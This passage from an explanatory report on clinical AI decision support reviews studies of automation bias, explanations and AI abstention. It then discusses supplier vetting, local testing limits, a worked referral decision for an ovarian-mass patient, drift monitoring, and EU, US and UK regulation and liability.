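| Ranked list | 65% (first entry) | 2.5 points | 80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points | 30% |

The last column covers cases in which both GPT-4's diagnosis and its reasons were wrong. For the list, the column shows how often radiologists chose the first entry. Only the 12.2-point gain was statistically significant.

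Radiologists followed GPT-4's wrong diagnoses about as often with step-by-step reasoning as without it, so Spitzer and colleagues' figures don't clearly support their conclusion that the reasoning helps physicians identify and correct the model's errors. Some of the benefit probably came from better advice, since GPT-4 was right on 16 of the 20 cases when it reasoned step by step and on 15 when it didn't. The reasoning brought no significant gain when the researchers kept only cases on which GPT-4 was equally correct in every form of its advice, but that comparison dropped the cases in which the advice differed most. In another analysis, which adjusted for GPT-4's correctness, radiologists still did better with the reasoning. It may have helped mainly by making them more likely to accept right diagnoses.

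The ranked list had the most worrying result. Radiologists chose its first entry in 80% of the cases described above, and in 63% of cases where the diagnosis was wrong but the reasons were sound, even though a list is supposed to encourage doctors to consider alternatives. These percentages are based on few cases, because only seven of the 20 lists began with a wrong diagnosis. GPT-4's lists also lack the coverage guarantee of conformal ones. Still, a hospital shouldn't assume that showing several diagnoses makes doctors more careful.

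Some other studies favour explanations. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* found that explanations improved accuracy, but participants saw only correct advice. In such a study, an explanation that made all advice more persuasive, right or wrong, would look helpful.

*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful*, a review of explanations for medical images, describes a test in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with an AI's prediction, and 88.5% when they also saw a heatmap. The gain from adding the heatmap was too small to distinguish from chance. The reviewers judged only eight of the studies they covered, about 16%, to have a low risk of bias. There is therefore some evidence that explanations can improve diagnosis, but it is limited, and the evidence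 that they help doctors reject wrong advice is even more limited.

### Telling people how reliable the AI is

Doctors might do better if they knew how often the AI is right in cases like the one they are treating. *Beyond Confidence Scores* (Wang et al., 2026) recommends giving physicians this information, based on a controlled study of 272 people. Telling participants the AI's overall accuracy didn't improve their decisions, but telling them its accuracy on similar past cases did, especially when the AI was confident but wrong.

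The 272 people were almost certainly not physicians. Four of the five authors had already described an experiment with the same numbers of participants and groups in *Beyond Predictions* (Behzad, Gurney and colleagues, 2025). They recruited American adults through the website Prolific and asked them to guess whether other people earned more than $80,000 a year. They chose this task partly because, unlike medical diagnosis, it requires no expert knowledge.

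Each participant made 40 guesses. One group had no AI, and the other four saw a model's predictions, of which 32 were right:

- The first of these groups saw nothing else.
- Another learned beforehand that the model was 80% accurate.
- A third saw the model's confidence in each prediction.
- The fourth saw the 80% figure and the model's accuracy for "similar individuals".

The researchers calculated the accuracy for similar individuals by training a decision tree to sort people by whether the model tended to be right about them, then reporting the share of correct predictions in each person's branch. In the ovarian hospital, the equivalent might be "right for 70% of women with scans like this one". Someone would again have to choose which women count as similar.

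If this is the same experiment, the benefit when the AI was wrong but confident is puzzling. Behzad and colleagues selected cases in which the model's confidence and its accuracy on similar cases were either both high or both low. For half of the model's eight errors, both were misleadingly high. In those cases, people could have taken a warning from the accuracy on similar cases only if it was noticeably lower than the stated confidence, though still high.

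The two accounts also differ on overall accuracy. The 2025 paper found that any information about the AI's performance improved decisions compared with none, whereas the 2026 article found no benefit from the overall figure. They may have used different comparison groups. Behzad and colleagues also say that similar-case accuracy was only slightly better than ordinary confidence at helping people judge when to trust the model. Participants found out after every guess whether they were right. Such feedback helps people learn when to rely on an AI, but few doctors get it. Showing similar-case accuracy is worth testing on clinicians, but this experiment doesn't establish that it works for them.

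Some evidence, again from beginners, supports general warnings. *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition* reports that a warning reduced the bias that 175 university students picked up from an AI while sorting tissue samples for an invented disease. The students' average age was 18.5.

### When the AI withholds its answer

The simulations of breast screening described earlier assumed that when an AI passes a case to a radiologist, the radiologist decides as if there were no AI. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, with 259 clinicians and the same three diseases as the *JAMA* trial. The clinicians could choose antibiotics for pneumonia, diuretics for heart failure and steroids for COPD.

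Each clinician treated three patients without AI and then six with it. One group saw every prediction, including the wrong ones. In the other group, the message "the model defers to you" replaced the wrong predictions and a few right ones. The researchers used the known diagnoses to decide what to withhold, so they hid every error, which no real detector could do. These are the results for the predictions that they marked for withholding:

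| | Right treatment decisions | Given when not needed | Missed when needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 40% | 31% |
| Prediction shown | 50% | 55% | 41% |
| Prediction withheld | 55% | 41% | 42% |

Withholding wrong predictions prevented the extra unnecessary treatment but not the extra missed treatment. Before starting, clinicians in this group had to confirm that a withheld prediction meant the AI "may or may not believe the patient has the condition". Jabbour and colleagues suggest that some clinicians still took a withheld prediction as a sign that the disease was absent, or that they thought more readily of the diseases the AI did mention. Tiredness is another possible explanation, because the cases without AI always came first and both AI groups missed about the same share of needed treatments.

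Among clinicians who had never used decision support software in their practice, the share of missed treatments was 13 percentage points higher when the AI withheld its prediction than when they worked without AI. The difference was only 2 points for clinicians who had used such software. The study was too small to compare the groups reliably, and the experienced users were also more likely to be physicians, older and male. Training might help, but the study didn't test it.

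A nurse who saw COMPOSER label a patient "indeterminate" would be in a similar position, and so would a doctor whose out-of-distribution detector had blocked a result. If the ovarian model withheld its estimate for the 58-year-old, her doctor might be mildly reassured by the missing result and not refer her. Hospitals therefore have to test which cases the system abstains on and what clinicians do when it abstains.

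### Rejected advice and ignored alerts

Clinicians also make mistakes by refusing good advice. *Native Intelligence Emerges from Large-Scale Clinical Practice* (2025) studied AI support for diagnosing eye disease. When the AI's first choice differed from theirs, trainees changed 75.4% of their preliminary decisions and experts changed 42.6%. Of the decisions that participants kept, 19.5% were errors that the AI's advice could have corrected, and 3.5% were correct decisions kept despite a wrong suggestion. Refusing advice would be right more often if the AI were less accurate.

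Beginners can make the mistake of following wrong advice and also of rejecting correct advice. *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support* tested a mock AI for middle-ear infections that was right 86% of the time. Medical students, followed by the least experienced doctors, were the most likely to follow the AI when it was wrong and to keep a wrong diagnosis when the AI was right. Someone who finds a case hard to judge will also find it hard to judge advice about the case. The most experienced doctors were the most accurate with the AI's help.

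Experience only partly protects clinicians from wrong AI predictions. In the study of withheld predictions, wrong predictions reduced accuracy by 18 points among nurse practitioners and physician assistants, and by 10 among physicians. Zhu, Sui and colleagues (2026), in *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot*, watched 16 clinicians use a risk tool already installed in their hospitals. Senior clinicians examined the data behind its predictions more actively than junior ones. Clinicians were more confident with the tool, but their accuracy didn't change significantly.

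Vignettes may exaggerate or understate automation bias. In both of Jabbour's experiments, half of the AI-assisted cases involved a bad prediction, and the clinicians couldn't examine the patient. Doctors on a ward can look for other evidence, but they have less time, and they may be less alert if the AI is usually right.

Clinicians stop responding to warnings when there are too many and most are false. This alert fatigue is particularly hard to study with vignettes because it builds up over weeks. With the first Epic sepsis model, only 12% of alerts at Michigan were for patients with sepsis. A doctor who assumed every alert was false would have been right 88% of the time, but would also have dismissed every true alert.

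*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) describes a language model that checked clinicians' work during real patient visits and marked its concerns green, yellow or red, with red the most serious. Over time, clinicians who received the alerts began to avoid common mistakes before any alert appeared. But the clinicians who left the most visits marked red got worse again towards the end of the study, and the researchers suspect that they had disengaged. This could be alert fatigue, though the pattern of alerts can't show whether these clinicians were tired of the warnings or disagreed with them.

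## Deciding whether and how to use a system

A hospital has the most influence over a supplier before it signs the contract, when it can ask how the system behaves across groups and for individual patients, and refuse to buy without evidence.

### Six questions for the supplier

A bad answer to an early question makes the later ones hardly worth asking.

1. Which patients and equipment did the developer test? The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance for developers, recommends describing the data well enough for a clinician to judge whether they represent her own patients. The hospital should also ask about scanners, dates and the definition of the outcome, which explained most of the gap between Epic's sepsis results and Michigan's. A poor answer is "validated on 50,000 patients", with no hospitals, machines or years.
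2. How accurate is it here? The best evidence is a silent run on the hospital's own patients. A poor answer is an AUROC from somewhere else, or a local AUROC with no check of calibration near the threshold.
3. How accurate is it for the groups we treat? The supplier should give numbers of patients as well as percentages. "We found no significant difference between groups" is a poor answer if one group had 20 people in it, because so small a test would miss a large difference.
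4. What does the input check compare, and how many alarms will it raise each week? A supplier can find out by running the check on last month's records. "The system flags low-confidence cases" is a poor answer, since confidence hardly detected unfamiliar medical images at all.
5. For what share of patients would the advice change if you rebuilt the model? A poor answer is a confidence interval for the AUROC, which describes the average. For a language model, the hospital should ask how often repeated runs disagree.
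6. When does the system withhold its answer, and what do clinicians do then? "It is 98% accurate on the cases it answers" is a poor answer if the supplier doesn't add how many cases it answers, and how many sick patients it misses among them.

Two published standards help mainly with the first three questions. TRIPOD+AI, from 2024, lists 27 items that a study of a prediction model should report, including results for important subgroups. PROBAST+AI, from 2025, helps readers judge whether a study's design could have biased its results and whether the study's patients resemble the readers' own. A hospital needs both because a study can report all 27 items and still describe a bad model.

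### How little a local test can prove

Suppose a hospital tests a yes-or-no system on 20 women who have had part of an ovary removed, and it is right about all of them. If the true error rate is e, the chance of seeing no errors in n patients is (1 − e)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the error rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Patients tested, with no errors | The error rate could still be |
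|---|---|
| 20 | 14% |
| 60 | 5% |
| 300 | 1% |

One error among the 20 would raise the limit to 22%. If the hospital sees 400 women with ovarian masses a year and 5% have had this surgery, it needs one year to test 20 and 15 years to test 300, by which time it will have replaced the scanner and probably the model.

Several hospitals can pool their results if they use the same version of the system on similar equipment. Otherwise, the hospital can tell clinicians not to use the output for these women. That only works for groups that staff can recognise beforehand, so it wouldn't work for a rare type of tumour, which often can't be identified until after surgery.

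### A decision about the woman of 58

The ovarian model gives the 58-year-old woman a risk of 0.14. Her measurements pass the distance check, 21 of 100 refitted models put her below the referral threshold of 0.10, and her prediction set contains both "benign" and "malignant".

Her doctor can learn less from these results than it might seem. The distance check covers only the information the model receives. The split among the 100 models shows how much the estimate depends on the training sample. The 21 models therefore don't mean a 21% chance that she can safely go without a referral, and all 100 could share a mistake. The prediction set adds no information to the 0.14. None of this is a reason to depart from the hospital's rule, which is to refer her.

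Her doctor also knows about the family history, which in the earlier invented figures raises the risk from 0.14 to 0.35, multiplying the odds by about 3.3. The scan may also show whether the solid area has blood flow. The risk is 0.24 if it does and 0.04 if it doesn't. If family history multiplies the odds by 3.3 in both groups, the doctor can combine the two findings.

What she should do with the result depends on how the harms compare. The threshold for any action is

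threshold = 1 ÷ (1 + harm of a missed cancer ÷ harm of acting needlessly)

For referral, the hospital's ratio of nine to one gives a threshold of 0.10. The threshold for surgery is higher because a needless operation does more harm than a needless appointment. If the woman and her surgeon think a missed cancer is three times as bad as needless surgery, the threshold for operating without further tests is 0.25.

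| What the doctor uses | Risk | Refer (0.10) | Operate now (0.25) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 0.14 | Yes | No |
| Model and family history | 0.35 | Yes | Yes |
| Both, and no blood flow | 0.12 | Yes | No |
| Both, and blood flow | 0.51 | Yes | Yes |

She should refer the woman whatever the scan shows, so there's no need to wait for it. But the scan could change the decision about the operation. A frail woman of 85, for whom surgery is dangerous, might regard needless surgery as just as bad as a missed cancer. Her threshold would be 0.50, and even in the last row the choice would be close. Someone who thinks a missed cancer is nine times as bad as needless surgery would choose the operation in every row.

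The family history figure may come from as few as six women, so the last three rows are rough estimates. The doctor can be fairly sure that family history raises the risk, but not by how much.

NHS Resolution, which handles negligence claims against the health service in England, advises hospitals to document any reasons for following or overriding an AI's recommendation. A doctor's note might read: "Model version 2.1 gave 0.14, threshold 0.10. Measurements checked against the scan. Mother and sister had ovarian cancer, which the model does not use. Blood flow to be assessed. Referred; patient agrees." If someone later finds a fault in the model, the family history and the scan will still support the referral.

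A doctor who decided not to refer her would need to record information that wasn't in the model's inputs, such as a repeat scan showing that the solid area was clotted blood. General distrust of software wouldn't justify the decision.

### Monitoring after introduction

A model that passed every test can get worse, and a hospital may be slow to learn this from patients' outcomes. A laboratory can tell within weeks whether a surgically removed mass was malignant. But if the hospital didn't refer a woman, a cancer may take years to appear, and another hospital may find it.

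Changes in outputs give an earlier warning. In the developers' test, the ovarian model referred 38% of women. If the hospital scans 100 women a month, it should expect about 38 referrals, though the number will usually vary between 28 and 48 by chance. If it drops to 20, something has changed, perhaps the patients, the scanner or the software, and staff have to find out what. NHS Resolution advises hospitals to record the measures and limits they use to detect drift, and how staff report problems.

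Some predictions also change the outcome they predict. Suppose a model gives 100 patients a 0.30 risk of deteriorating, and 30 of them would do so under the usual care. Nurses respond to the alerts, and early treatment prevents deterioration in 20 of the 30. Only 10 patients deteriorate, so the model appears to have overestimated the risk threefold. If the developer retrains it on these records to correct the apparent error, similar patients will get an estimate near 0.10, the alerts will stop, and the early treatment may stop too. Effective treatment made asthma look protective in the pneumonia data in the same way.

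To avoid this, the hospital has to record who received treatment because of an alert. It can compare results from before and after the launch, as the COMPOSER study did, or introduce the system on some wards before others. The ovarian model is easier to monitor in this respect, because a referral doesn't change whether the mass is malignant.

Software updates can change the advice for individual patients in ways that overall results don't show. A new version might refer 380 of 1,000 women, as the old one did, with the same AUROC, yet drop 25 women whom the old version referred and add 25 others. With a flip rate of 0.34, the 58-year-old could easily be one of those whose advice changes. If the update came between two of her appointments, the hospital might reverse its recommendation even though nothing about her had changed. Before switching, a hospital can run both versions on the same recent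 patients and have a clinician review each patient whose recommendation changes. The contract should require the supplier to announce updates, which matters most for language models that a supplier runs on its own computers.

### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act of 2024 sets the most detailed duties. Article 13 requires the provider of a high-risk system to supply instructions covering its accuracy, its known risks and, where appropriate, the input data it needs and its performance for particular groups. Article 14 requires the system to be designed so that the people overseeing it can interpret and override its output and stay aware of automation bias. Article 26 requires the hospital to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

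Hospitals can't yet rely on these duties. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and to 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI in products under Annex I, which includes medical devices. A system already on the market by then stays exempt until its design changes significantly, so a supplier could avoid the duties for years by keeping an old design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed. The regulation lets the European Commission limit some duties where product law already gives equal protection.

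Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions that affect them, but only for uses listed in Annex III. That list includes triage of emergency patients but not a medical device that estimates the risk of ovarian cancer, so the 58-year-old would not have this right. Even where the right exists, it covers the system's role and the main elements of the decision, which a hospital could describe without knowing why the model gave 0.14.

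US law exempts decision support software from FDA oversight if it meets four conditions: it doesn't analyse images or signals, it works from medical information, it supports a professional's decision, and it lets the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations. For the last condition, the FDA recommends, in non-binding guidance, that developers describe the method, data and test results in plain language, and show the professional any missing or unexpected values for the patient.

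A chest X-ray classifier always fails the first condition. The ovarian model uses measurements a sonographer has already recorded, so it might qualify, depending partly on whether the FDA saw its estimate as support or as a specific diagnosis. Sepsis alerts probably don't qualify, because the FDA thinks clinicians have too little time to review urgent recommendations. Covington's *5 key takeaways from FDA's revised clinical decision support (CDS) software guidance* (2026) notes that the agency still hasn't explained which decisions count as time-critical.

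Software that nobody can review is legal in the United States, but the FDA regulates it as a device. Developers can get an exemption from this regulation by making their software open to review, but that doesn't give patients a right to an explanation.

The UK relies on its general rules for medical devices, data protection and clinical safety to regulate clinical AI. HTN's *National commission into AI regulation highlights shared accountability, post-market surveillance, innovation* (2026) reports that 73% of respondents to a call for evidence, which drew 761 responses, disagreed that the current framework was sufficient. The National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare (2026) published its recommendations on 10 September. They include continuous monitoring of devices in use and public access to safety information, according to the Royal College of Radiologists' *RCR welcomes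 expert commission's blueprint for healthcare AI regulation*. The government has yet to respond to the recommendations.

| Question | EU AI Act, once it applies | FDA guidance, for exempt software | UK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can the system handle this input? | Instructions describe suitable inputs | Should show missing or unexpected values | General device rules |
| How accurate is it for this patient? | Accuracy overall and, where appropriate, by group | Should give test results and weak subgroups | General device rules |
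| Why did it give this output? | Help with interpretation, but no right to an explanation for most devices | Should show the basis for the recommendation | Guidance asks for interpretable outputs |

None of these rules requires an estimate of accuracy for the individual patient, such as an interval or a flip rate. In Britain, NHS Resolution wants AI recommendations to be "interpretable by the clinician" but doesn't define the term. A hospital could buy a system with heatmaps to meet this standard and still learn very little about any single output.

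### Who is liable

English courts judge a doctor's care by asking whether a responsible body of professional opinion would support it, and whether that opinion has a logical basis. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of legal experts, expects the same test to apply to AI, according to Clyde & Co's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026). A doctor who doesn't understand a tool well enough, or doesn't oversee its output, may be found negligent.

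Suppose the model had given the 58-year-old an estimate of 0.04, her doctor had relied on it and not referred her, and she turned out to have cancer. A court would want to know whether the doctor realised that the model ignores family history. If the estimate had instead been 0.14 and the doctor had overridden it, the doctor would have to justify doing so. Not using AI at all could also be negligent, as in the taskforce's example of a radiologist who ignores a system that is effective at finding tumours.

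The patient also has to prove that proper care would probably have prevented the harm. This is hard to prove if nobody can reconstruct what the system would have shown, which is one reason for a hospital to log which version it was using on each date.

An NHS hospital trust owes patients a duty of care that it can't delegate, so Clyde & Co think it is unlikely to escape liability by blaming a defective tool. Suing the developer is harder, because it is doubtful whether Britain's 1987 product liability law covers software that isn't part of a physical product. The law might cover a scanner with built-in AI but not a chatbot. In 2024 the EU decided to treat software as a product if it reaches the market after 9 December 2026.

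Lawton, Morgan and colleagues (2024), in *Clinicians risk becoming 'liability sinks' for artificial intelligence*, argue that these rules push blame towards the doctor, who absorbs legal responsibility for a system that somebody else designed. She may not know that the training data included few patients like the one she is treating, and she can only accept the system's recommendation or replace it. Yet a claim against her is cheaper to prove than a defect in opaque software, and her employer can pay. She could seek a contribution from the developer, but the contract may rule that out.

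The argument is stronger about blame than about money. NHS Resolution expects patients to sue the treating organisation far more often than the developer, and its schemes cover negligence by staff who use AI. But an employer usually pays for an employee's negligence only after a court or settlement has found the employee at fault. *Artificial intelligence in clinical decision‐making* adds that a lawsuit can harm a doctor professionally and personally even if she pays nothing, and that developers who are never liable have little reason to improve their systems.

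A doctor who reasonably relied on a tool has a defence, which Lawton and colleagues tend to understate. If the defence succeeds and the trust has also taken proper care, the patient may have to claim against the developer under a law that might not cover software. If it doesn't, the patient would bear the loss caused by the error.

Doctors could meet a legal standard of "understanding" a tool if courts take that to mean knowing whom the developer tested it on, what it leaves out and how often it is wrong, because a hospital can give them that information from the supplier's answers. Hardly any doctor could meet the standard if it means knowing why a black box gave an output of 0.14.

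Lawton and colleagues would prefer systems that predict what would happen under each treatment and leave the recommendation to the doctor and patient. This would give the doctor a real decision to make. But ordinary prediction models can't make these predictions, for the reasons Carriero and colleagues gave.

American law is no clearer. In Health Tech World's *AI could bring healthcare liability challenges, experts warn*, Michelle Mello of Stanford's law school expects courts to resolve the issues eventually, but to rule inconsistently at first. According to the article, the parties may also blame one another and may already have shifted liability by contract. A hospital can shift liability in its own contract by requiring the supplier to carry insurance and repay the cost of claims that its software causes.
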